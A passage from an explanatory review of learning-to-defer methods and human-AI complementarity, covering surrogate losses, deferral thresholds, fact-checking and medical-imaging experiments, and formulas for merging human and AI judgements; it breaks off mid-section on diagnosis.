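Since the denominators are the same, "defer" gets the largest number when m is larger than every p(y | x), which is the ideal rule when there is no consultation cost. If a scan has a 60% probability of disease and the doctor is right on 70% of such scans, the numbers for "disease", "no disease" and "defer" are 0.35, 0.24 and 0.41, so the system defers. If the doctor is right on only 50% of them, the numbers are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the system answers "disease".

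Researchers call a surrogate consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the true deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first consistent surrogate for deferral to an expert. Madras and colleagues had earlier weighted the model's loss and the person's loss by the probability of deferring. When Mozannar and Sontag tried their version of this method on images with ten possible labels, the system learned never to defer. The model's loss on its training images shrank towards zero while the person's stayed constant, so keeping every case gave a lower training loss than deferring.

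### What the guarantees cover

Consistency assumes that the model can be any function, but real models come from a limited class. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied one of the simplest classes, in which the AI and the deferral rule each divide the cases with a straight boundary. They built data for which some pair of boundaries made no errors, but none of the earlier methods they tested found a good pair.

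They also proved that the problem is computationally hard. Even if a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = RP, because it would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Finding one perfect straight boundary is easy, but finding two together is hard. Suppose the person always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only for cases that lie on the "keep" side of one boundary and the "yes" side of the other. Learning such an overlap of two regions was already known to be hard.

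One exact algorithm for moderately sized problems turns the task into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. The program has two yes/no variables for each training case. In a test with 1,000 noisy training cases, the algorithm had an error of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and a best achievable error of 7.5%.

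They also proposed a new surrogate that works for larger problems and reached 17.8% in the same test:

−2 × log( q(correct answer) + r × q(defer) )

When the person was right, training with this surrogate loss can raise either number, so the model is not penalised for failing to learn a case that the person can handle. If the chosen class contains a perfect pair, the pair that minimises this surrogate is also perfect. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their surrogate was also consistent in the original sense. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is. They also found surrogates that have both guarantees and allow for more general costs, such as a fee for each consultation.

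| Surrogate | Gives the ideal rule if the model can be any function | Gives a perfect pair if the chosen class contains one |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Yes | No |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Yes, proved in 2024 | Yes |

A hospital with several doctors must also decide which doctor should get each case. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives surrogate losses for this problem with a more practical kind of guarantee. For a given class of models, the guarantee limits how far the deferral loss can be from its best value when the surrogate loss is close to its own best value. These surrogates could still miss a perfect solution within the class. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), by the same researchers, gives surrogates that avoid this problem under some additional assumptions.

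A trained system may not follow the ideal rule in practice. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its guarantee assumes conditions stay the same after deployment, and that it does not ensure that training a neural network on a finite number of cases will reach the minimum.

### Training together or adding a rule later

All the surrogates in the table train the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can specialise in the cases that people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups of cases, where the person is perfect on one group and the model is too simple to learn both. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and may fit neither, whereas joint training lets it concentrate on the group that the person can't handle. Over 200 simulated data sets of this type, joint training made the team 6.4 percentage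 points more accurate on average than separate training.

Mozannar and colleagues point out that a jointly trained model may do badly on the cases it learned to hand over. If the doctor is away, the hospital is left with a worse AI than it could have had.

Joint training is often not an option with today's large models. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining them can be prohibitively expensive. The usual alternative is to leave the model unchanged and learn only the deferral rule. The ideal rule then compares the chance that the person is right with the chance that the model's actual answer is right, and that answer may not be the most probable one.

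Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a simple way to decide which cases to hand over. Applied to a person and an AI, the method gives each past case a score of +1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the AI was right, and 0 otherwise. For any type of case, the average score is the person's accuracy minus the AI's. A small network learns to predict the score from the AI's output probabilities, and the system hands the case to the person if the predicted score exceeds a threshold, c. The loss from a wrong decision equals the distance between the true difference in accuracy and c, so mistakes do little damage when the two are close.

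This method can identify a specialist's strengths only if the AI's outputs are correlated with them. Otherwise, the learned rule does no better than a threshold. In the example with 200 scans, the AI's confidence happened to differ between the two groups. If it had been 75% for both, a rule that used only the AI's outputs could not have distinguished them, and would have needed data on which patients the doctor had examined.

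### When the AI is better on every input

If, on every input, the AI is more likely than the person to be right, the ideal rule never defers to the person, and the team is as accurate as the AI alone. Since never deferring is always an option, the ideal rule never makes a team less accurate than the AI.

A rule estimated from data offers no such protection. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of scans and the doctor on 75%, with independent errors, in each of 20 equally large groups of patients. For each group, the hospital has 50 past scans with both the doctor's answer and the correct one. It hands a group to the doctor if the doctor got more of those 50 scans right than the AI did. By chance, this will happen in about a quarter of the groups, or about five of the 20. Accuracy would fall by 5 points in each of those groups, and by more than one point overall, compared with using the AI alone.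 With 1,000 past scans per group, the chance of this mistake would be about 0.3% for each group.

In this example, 50 scans per group already means 1,000 scans with two labels each. Mozannar and colleagues stress that such data is expensive, because each case needs both the person's answer and a correct label from another source, such as a consensus of three radiologists. The real data sets in their tests ranged from about 1,000 to 25,000 cases.

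A shortage of data also hurts some methods more than others. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person who always recognised five of ten kinds of image and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, their joint method reached 70.1% accuracy, while a method that trained one network to classify the images and another to predict the person's errors reached 62.3%. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that even a very small network for the deferral rule could fit its training cases closely and then fail on new ones.

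Several methods reduce the number of human answers needed for training. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict where people make mistakes and used its predictions for another 50,000. The resulting team was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for a team that used separate confidence scores. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) asks experts about only selected training cases. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses as few as two human answers per label and generates the rest artificially. But it used simulated experts who were always right on certain labels, and two answers per label would reveal little about a doctor's strengths, which are less clear-cut.

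### Errors that never reach a person

With a threshold of 70%, the AI in the first example keeps 900 scans and gets 60 of them wrong. The doctor never sees those 60 scans, which account for 60 of the AI's 100 errors, so even a perfect doctor could raise the total number of correct answers only to 940.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. The AI makes 50 of its errors on the 850 scans where it is more than 90% confident, but the doctor would make 205 errors on the same scans. Deferring them all to the doctor would therefore add 155 errors.

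In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with 5,000 human-labelled images, the team that used separate confidence scores let the AI keep 79% of the images, and the AI got 96.1% of those right. For every 100 images, the team made 4.9 errors, including about 3.1 that no person saw. With Mozannar and Sontag's own method, the AI kept only 52% of the images and got 99.2% of those right, which left about 0.4 unseen errors per 100 images. Handing almost half the images to people worked because people were 95% accurate on this dataset, and a team with a much weaker human can't hand over that many.

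To catch confident errors, a system needs a signal other than low confidence. A learned rule can provide one if the AI is confidently wrong on a recognisable type of case and the past cases include enough examples of it. If the errors follow no visible pattern, the hospital can have people check a random sample of the cases the AI keeps. They could then estimate how often the AI is confidently wrong, but they wouldn't know which of the unchecked scans it got wrong.

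### Cases that are hard for both

Low confidence may just mean that a case is hard for everyone. If a scan is so blurred that both the AI and the doctor can only guess, deferring it takes up the doctor's time and leaves accuracy unchanged. If the doctor has time for only 100 scans, the blurred scan also takes the place of one he could have helped with.

Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes, then trained a smaller and a larger model on them. A confidence threshold kept sending images from these classes to the larger model, which did no better on them. Learned deferral rules did better than the threshold over a wide range of deferral rates because they didn't defer images where the smaller model's confidence was extremely low, which left more deferrals for other images.

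### When the inputs change

After a hospital buys a new scanner, its AI may still be 95% confident but right on only 80% of scans. If the threshold for handing over cases is based on the AI's old accuracy curve, the system will keep cases that the doctor would now read better.

In another experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained two models on data in which some kinds of image were ten times as common as others, then tested them on equal numbers of each kind. The larger model did better on the rare kinds. A learned rule detected this and deferred those images to the larger model, and its advantage over the threshold grew with the mismatch between training and test data. However, learned rules can also go out of date. The hospital would need human answers and correct labels for images from the new scanner to find out where the two curves now cross.

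### When the person changes

A doctor's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If an AI would correctly clear 75% of the healthy patients among the deferred cases, handing those patients to the radiologists would raise accuracy in the early morning and lower it in the late morning.

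When a person's accuracy changes over time, the ideal rule has to use their current chance of being right. Mou and colleagues trained systems to do this and tested them on images with simulated people, whose accuracy changed as it had for three real annotators. The systems were 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. The gains were similar with the annotators' recorded answers, although the smallest was not clearly different from zero. Most of the benefit came from learning each annotator's usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, but feedback mattered more when the person departed from that pattern.

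Deferring cases to a person can itself make that person less accurate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a person who first warms up and then tires as deferred cases accumulate. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then falls towards 50%, reaching about 72% once the person has handled half of the session's cases. Because each deferral affects the person's accuracy on later cases, the system has to plan ahead. It may be better for the AI to take a moderately hard case now so that the person is fresh for a harder one later. In simulations, their system was more accurate than existing methods that deferred the same share of cases, but the researchers have not yet shown that real people's fatigue is as predictable as their curves.

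A system learns about the person only from the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues point out that if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert has recovered. They suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. A stronger AI has fewer cases worth deferring, so it depends more on these checks to track how well the person is currently performing.

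## Experiments in which a stronger AI handed cases to people

Experiments with deferral are rare. In the preprint of their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues count only three experiments out of more than 100 in which researchers divided the parts of a task between people and the AI in advance. Google DeepMind has since run one of the most detailed tests.

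### Checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, the researchers took the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

The AI was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they meant for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The AI's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of outputs that gave that verdict. If 24 of 33 outputs gave the verdict "accurate",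 the AI's confidence in that answer was 73%. These confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

The raters were 475 online crowdworkers with no particular skill in fact-checking, who could also search the web. An average of 5.5 of them rated each sentence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. The raters' majority vote was also less accurate than the AI, at 80.6% according to the main text or 84.7% according to the appendix.

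The researchers then used a confidence threshold of 62% and deferred the 280 sentences at or below it. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the raters' majority vote on 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain. The gain formula gives the same result, since 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total:

0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 0.016

This amounts to about 30 sentences. Raters had to review about nine sentences to reduce the total number of errors by one. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings per hour, that took roughly two hours of paid work.

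The AI decided the other 1,638 sentences alone and got about 125 of them wrong, more than half of its 236 errors. So with this threshold, even perfect raters could have raised accuracy only to 93.5%.

Without deferral, the people rated all the sentences. Those who had the AI's help did better than those without it, but they stayed below 87.7% and did not beat the AI.

### What to show people on deferred cases

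The first raters did not see any of the AI's work. A system that defers a sentence to a person could also show them the AI's findings, but the AI is wrong on about 40% of the deferred sentences, so its conclusions could easily mislead them.

Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence. The last group saw two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a debate. The table shows individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 deferred sentences for three of the groups.

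| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All deferred sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Search results with evidence were the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy. With them, raters did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters even more when it was right, but they then accepted many of its errors, which researchers call over-reliance. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its overall verdict and confidence. The verdict alone had no statistically clear effect on accuracy for sentences the AI got wrong.

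Raters who read a quotation still have to reach their own verdict, so the quotation can help them judge correctly even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who always copied the AI's verdict would score 60.5% on these sentences, so deferring to them would not change the team's accuracy.

Neither search results without selected quotations nor the debate made much difference. Raters may have ignored them. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

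The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its errors. Every form of help also made raters slower, which adds to the cost of each corrected error.

### Practice changes the result

The ten groups were too small for useful majority votes, so the researchers showed search results and evidence to another 264 raters. Individually, these raters were right on 75.1% of the deferred sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, 3.6 points above the AI alone. People reviewed about four sentences for each net error corrected.

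But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, as the researchers acknowledge.

A later wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Individual raters without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the deferred sentences they scored 74.1%, almost as high as the earlier group with evidence. The table shows overall accuracy when the practised raters' majority vote decided the deferred sentences.

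| What practised raters saw | Overall accuracy with deferral |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a meaningful difference. The fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically clear drop. Every version of the team still beat the AI alone.

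The later wave had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, which may be one reason none of its teams reached 91.3%. The best-supported conclusion about evidence is that it helped inexperienced raters by about 6 points on the deferred sentences. A company that employs the same fact-checkers for months may get most of that improvement from practice alone.

### How solid the gain is

The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, but the first gain probably wasn't all luck. Deferral beat the AI at a range of thresholds below 74%, and the 62% threshold worked again with the new ratings in the later wave. But that wave used the same sentences and AI outputs, so it didn't test whether the threshold would work on new sentences.

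The comparison is also between several human votes and one AI system. A single inexperienced rater without help was right on 67.3% of the deferred sentences, which would raise overall accuracy by about 1.0 point instead of 1.6. A single practised rater raised it by 2.0 points. So the gain doesn't depend on having several raters, although more votes made it larger. The AI's answer was also a majority vote, but all the votes came from one model, which can repeat the same mistake. The researchers did not test whether a second, differently built AI would have done as well as the crowd on the deferred sentences.

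Other features of the design may have understated how well people can do. The raters were crowdworkers, whereas trained fact-checkers produced the correct answers. Trained fact-checkers might have corrected more of the AI's errors, at a higher cost per hour. The researchers also counted a rater's "can't confidently assess" as an error, and the AI never gave that answer.

### Harder questions and a newer model

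Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested deferral on a much wider range of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up that Jain also led. The range included graduate-level science, long documents, factual questions and deception detection. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. This time the researchers chose the thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 952.

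The AI answered 68.9% of these questions correctly, and the majority vote of online participants was correct on 49.9%. The best deferral rule reached 69.3%, which was about four more correct answers than the AI gave alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the study was far too small to detect a real effect of this size.

The humans were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, a share more than twenty times the gain from handing questions to people. But the confidence scores couldn't be used to identify those questions, and the best handoff rules left at least 93% of all questions to the AI.

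In this study, unlike the fact-checking study, people were less accurate than the AI even on the questions where it was least confident. On 122 questions with particularly low AI confidence, the AI scored 37.7% and people without help scored 28.4%. Many of these questions were hard for both. Taking the right answer whenever either the AI or the majority of people had it would have given 53.3%, but nobody had a reliable way to do that.

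The AI's confidence was least useful on the questions where people did best relative to the AI. On one set of deception questions, people scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%. Across all three sets of deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence questions. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only a statistically unclear 5.3 points on those it got wrong. People were mostly adopting correct answers the AI already had, which made them more accurate but added little to what the AI could do alone.

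In the second experiment, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people to answer those on which its confidence was below 80%. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents and lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science. These figures are rough because each of the eight datasets supplied only about 15 of the 122 questions. Accuracy did not change on the deception questions. There, the AI's smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether anyone in it was behaving suspiciously.

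All participants were laypeople, and many of the questions called for an expert, so the experiment did not test whether deferring the science questions to scientists would have worked. It shows that a threshold that works for one task, AI and group of people may achieve almost nothing with others.

### Who should choose the cases

In both of these studies, the AI's confidence was the main factor in deciding who answered. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019; final version 2022) compared this arrangement with one in which the person decided, using 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. The AI, an image classifier from Google, labelled 77.0% of them correctly, while 149 people recruited online averaged 71.7% on their own.

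A second group could press a button to hand any photograph to the AI. They reached 74.0%, so they would have done better by handing over everything. The AI was much better at deciding when to hand over. The researchers had a third group label all 100 photographs, then calculated what each person and the AI would have scored as a team. The AI's answer counted if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the person's answer counted. These teams would have averaged 87.0%, 10 points more than the AI alone. Only 3 of the 146 teams would have been less accurate than the AI alone.

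The people were willing to use the AI. In a second experiment with 453 participants, the researchers advised some of them to hand the AI every photograph unless they were certain of the label. They handed over 34% of the photographs, compared with 13% among people without this advice. Their accuracy was only 76.7%, compared with 74.8% without the advice, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the system automatically handed over every photograph on which people were less than certain, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as for the AI alone.

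The underlying problem was that people didn't know which photographs they would get wrong. Their certainty rose with their accuracy on easier photographs, but was almost unrelated to it on photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label. Fügener and colleagues call the ability to judge one's own accuracy metaknowledge. Feedback did not improve it. In a later experiment, people who saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph handed over 12.4% of them, compared with 12.0% for people without feedback, and were no more accurate.

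The 10-point gain from the AI's choices should be treated with some caution. It comes from a replay, because the third group labelled every photograph without knowing that only some of their answers would count. The people may also have had an easier task than the AI. They chose from ten labels, each with example pictures, while the AI had learned to choose from 1,000. If the AI was not limited to the same ten, part of the gain came from the people's shorter list.

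The AI could still judge its own reliability on images unlike those it had learned from. When the researchers reduced the resolution of the photographs, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and a new group of people scored 48.1%. Deferral could raise accuracy to about 63% with the best threshold, although the researchers chose that threshold in hindsight.

### Whether people answer differently when an AI hands them a case

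*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing about deferral changes people's answers, which a replay cannot show. It used distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. The AI labelled 75.8% of the test images correctly, and people labelled 67.1% correctly.

Their system approximated the ideal rule instead of using a threshold. A second model, trained on earlier human answers, estimated the chance that people would label each photograph correctly.

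The researchers then recruited 196 people and gave each of them 20 photographs. One group received a random selection. Two groups received only deferred photographs, and the researchers told just one of them that an AI was choosing the photographs. The group that knew got 84.5% right and the group that didn't know got 83.7%, a difference well within chance. The AI would have got 60% of the deferred photographs right. At least for this task, knowing about the deferral did not change people's accuracy, which makes replays of similar tasks more believable.

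The team's overall accuracy was 80.0%, 4.2 points above the AI alone. The gain formula implies that the system deferred about 17% of the photographs, so people reviewed about four photographs for each net error corrected. The preprint of the meta-analysis lists the team's accuracy as 84%, but that figure matches people's accuracy on the deferred photographs. Using it as the team's accuracy would roughly double the apparent gain.

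This experiment was only partly live, because the system selected the photographs to defer before people worked on them, and the researchers calculated the team's score afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues found a smaller gain of 1.4 points on a yes/no task, which leaves less room for deferral, with a system that did not learn where people were strong.

Participants given deferred photographs rated their satisfaction higher, at about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.35 for those given random ones, whether or not they knew about the AI. They were also more confident in their ability to do the task. This is understandable, since the system had picked photographs that people were likely to get right.

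### Breast cancer screening

Medical studies of deferral have used far more cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built CoDoC, a system that can add deferral to an existing medical AI without changing it. CoDoC takes only the AI's score for an image as input. From past cases, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and it defers images to clinicians in the range where they do better. Cancers are rare in screening, so few occur at any one score. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

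The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women who were not in its training data. Doctors found cancer in 414 of these women within 39 months. In the table, sensitivity is the share of these cancers that a method detected, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared. The last two columns give these shares as approximate numbers of women.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers detected | False alarms |
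|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 269 | 1,550 |
| One radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 260 | 1,830 |
| Deferral set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% | 267 | 890 |
| Deferral set for more detected cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% | 301 | 2,090 |

The AI was slightly better than the radiologist on both measures, but deferring some cases to that radiologist still improved on the AI alone. With the first setting, the team avoided about 660 false alarms but missed about two more cancers. The radiologist read about 15% of the mammograms, or about six for each net error avoided.

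With the second setting, the team detected about 32 more cancers than the AI alone but raised about 530 more false alarms. Its specificity was 2.1 percentage points lower than the AI's, which the researchers count as no worse because they allowed a margin of 5 points. But over 98% of the women were healthy, so the drop affected many people, and the team made more errors in total than the AI alone. The team would be the better choice only if the extra cancers detected justify about 17 false alarms each, plus the time a radiologist needs to read a third of the mammograms.

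British screening normally uses two radiologists, with a third opinion if necessary. This procedure had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%, which was better than the AI alone. When the AI handed cases to this procedure, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%.

The AI was also weaker than the radiologists in a German study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022). The study tested deferral on 82,851 mammography exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

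| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Deferral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI handled the exams on which it was confident, and the radiologist handled the rest. The AI could clear 63% of all exams without a radiologist. It was less accurate than the radiologist on average but more accurate on the exams it kept, so the team was more accurate than either alone. The researchers chose the confidence thresholds using separate data. But the data included only cancers that screening had found, so the study could not measure how many cancers the AI and both radiologists would all miss. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

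Both studies replayed readings that radiologists had made without AI. Google DeepMind (2023) called the settings in which it explored CoDoC "hypothetical". A radiologist who receives only the difficult exams may work differently from one who also sees many easy ones. The German simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every high-confidence cancer warning from the AI.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. All five had at least slightly higher sensitivity and specificity than the clinicians in this data. With three of them, deferral reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% without a significant loss of sensitivity. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's confidence could have improved results significantly.

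## Merging a human answer with a stronger AI's answer

With deferral, the doctor's answer replaces the AI's on some scans. The hospital could instead have the doctor and the AI read every scan independently and merge their answers with a formula. The doctor's answer can then change the result on any scan, but he has to read all of them.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose the AI estimates a 60% probability that a scan shows disease, and the doctor estimates 5%. A vote between them would be tied, but the doctor is much surer than the AI.

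The log-odds rule works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The AI's 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, and the doctor's 5% to odds of 1/19. Suppose that both are calibrated, that half of all patients have the disease, and that among patients with the same true condition, the doctor's judgement is unrelated to the AI's. Probability theory then allows the hospital to multiply the odds:

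odds(team) = 1.5 × 1/19 ≈ 0.079

This is a 7.3% probability of disease, so the team answers "no disease" with 92.7% confidence. The doctor's answer outweighs the AI's here, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, which gives the rule its name. If the disease is more or less common than 50%, the rule also has to subtract the base rate, the share of all patients who have the disease:

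log-odds(team) = log-odds(AI) + log-odds(human) − log-odds(base rate)

Without the last term, the rule would count the base rate twice. If 5% of patients have the disease, a doctor who sees a scan and estimates a 5% chance of disease has learned nothing from it, so the team's probability stays at the AI's 60%.

Suppose an AI and a doctor each read the same 1,000 scans, half of them from patients with the disease. The AI is 60% confident on 200 scans and 97.5% confident on 800, so it gets 900 right. The doctor is 95% confident on half of the scans and 55% confident on the other half, so he gets 750 right. If their judgements are independent, the doctor is 95% confident on 100 of the 200 scans where the AI is only 60% confident. The rule uses his answers on those 100 and gets 95 right, where the AI would have got 60. It uses the AI's answers on all other scans, so the total rises from 900 to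 935.

Deferring all 200 hesitant scans to the doctor would give 930 correct answers. Merging does slightly better because it still counts the AI's 60% confidence when the doctor is only 55% sure. But the doctor has to read 1,000 scans instead of 200, or about 29 for each net corrected error instead of about 7. In this example, the hospital could get the accuracy of merging with only 200 reviews by using the formula only on the hesitant scans, since the doctor never outweighs the AI on the other 800.

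### What correlation does to the gain

If the doctor and the AI both give a scan an 80% probability of disease, the log-odds rule gives 94%. That is correct if their estimates are based on independent evidence. If both are based on the same shadow in the image, the probability stays at 80%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derived how accurate the best possible merging can be when judgements are correlated. In their model, each party has a score for each possible answer, which is higher on average for the correct answer but also contains random noise. For a yes/no task, their result comes to

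s(team)² = (s(AI)² + s(human)² − 2ρ × s(AI) × s(human)) / (1 − ρ²)

Here s is accuracy converted to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% accuracy is 0, 75% is 0.67 and 90% is 1.28. The correlation ρ is between the noise in the two parties' scores, and it tends to be higher than the correlation between their errors. With the AI at 90% and the doctor at 75%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between scores | Accuracy of the best merging |
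|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% |
| 0.2 | 91.2% |
| 0.4 | 90.2% |
| 0.53 | 90.0% |
| 0.7 | 90.6% |

Most of the gain is gone at a correlation of 0.4, and all of it is gone at 0.53, which is the doctor's s divided by the AI's. The gain returns as the correlation rises further. At high correlations, the doctor's score mostly reveals the noise he shares with the AI, and the best formula corrects for that noise by moving the result away from his opinion. This correction requires exact scores and an exactly known correlation, so it is unlikely to help a real hospital.

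### Noisy photographs

Steyvers and colleagues tested merging on 1,200 photographs of animals and everyday objects, each distorted at four levels of noise. The 145 participants sorted the photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same photographs, and a statistical model merged the human and network answers. The model estimated the accuracy and bias of the humans and networks, and the correlation between them, from other photographs.

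The standard was that a human paired with a network had to be more accurate than both a pair of humans and a pair of different networks. The second comparison tests whether a person adds more than a second AI.

Some pairs of a human and a network met the standard even when both networks in the comparison were more accurate than the human. The estimated correlation between scores was about 0.4 for a human and a network, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks and about 0.7 for two humans. But across 320 comparisons, the mixed pairs won only when the human and the network were fairly close in accuracy. The theory predicts that mixed pairs can win across a wider range of accuracy gaps if the human and the network are uncorrelated, but even then a second network is the better partner if the gap is large enough.

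Merged answers were more accurate when they used the confidence of both the human and the network. On the noisiest photographs, human-network pairs averaged 74.8% accuracy. This fell to 73.8% without the human's confidence and to 70.1% without the network's. The human rates confidence only in the chosen category, on a three-level scale, whereas the network gives a probability for each of the 16 categories.

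### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested merging on a task that requires expert knowledge. Experts and language models saw two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The 171 experts made 503 judgements in all, across 100 abstracts. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023. Each model picked the version whose wording was more predictable to it, and the size of the difference in predictability served as its confidence.

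The merging formula is a logistic regression, which resembles the log-odds rule but learns its weights from past cases:

log-odds(version A) = b + w(human) × x(human) + w(AI) × x(AI)

Each x is a party's confidence, positive if the party chose version A and negative if it chose version B. Because the weights come from data, neither party has to be perfectly calibrated. A party whose confidence barely predicts its accuracy gets a small weight. The researchers always tested the formula on an abstract they had not used to fit it.

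All three models were slightly more accurate than the experts, who were right about 70% of the time. Adding an expert still improved all seven possible combinations of models. Pairing a model with an expert also worked better than pairing it with a second model, and the difference was statistically significant.

This was possible because the experts were right more often when they were more confident. According to the 2024 preprint of the study, they were right in 63.2% of low-confidence judgements, 66.5% of moderate-confidence ones and 81.9% of high-confidence ones. When the researchers replaced all confidence values with the same number, teams with an expert were no longer clearly better than teams of models. On the noisiest photographs from the earlier study, though, adding a human helped even without confidence values.

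The comparison with a second AI favored the experts, because all the models belonged to the same family and the same abstracts tended to be difficult for all of them. Yáñez and colleagues also chose models that were not the best at this task, and abstracts on which the gap between models and experts was smaller, because people might have nothing to add to a much stronger AI's answers. So the result applies to an AI that is a little more accurate than the person.

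### Merging diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) studied medical diagnosis, a task with thousands of possible answers. It used 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had submitted for 2,133 written case descriptions on an online training platform. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most probable diagnoses for the same cases. Four of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

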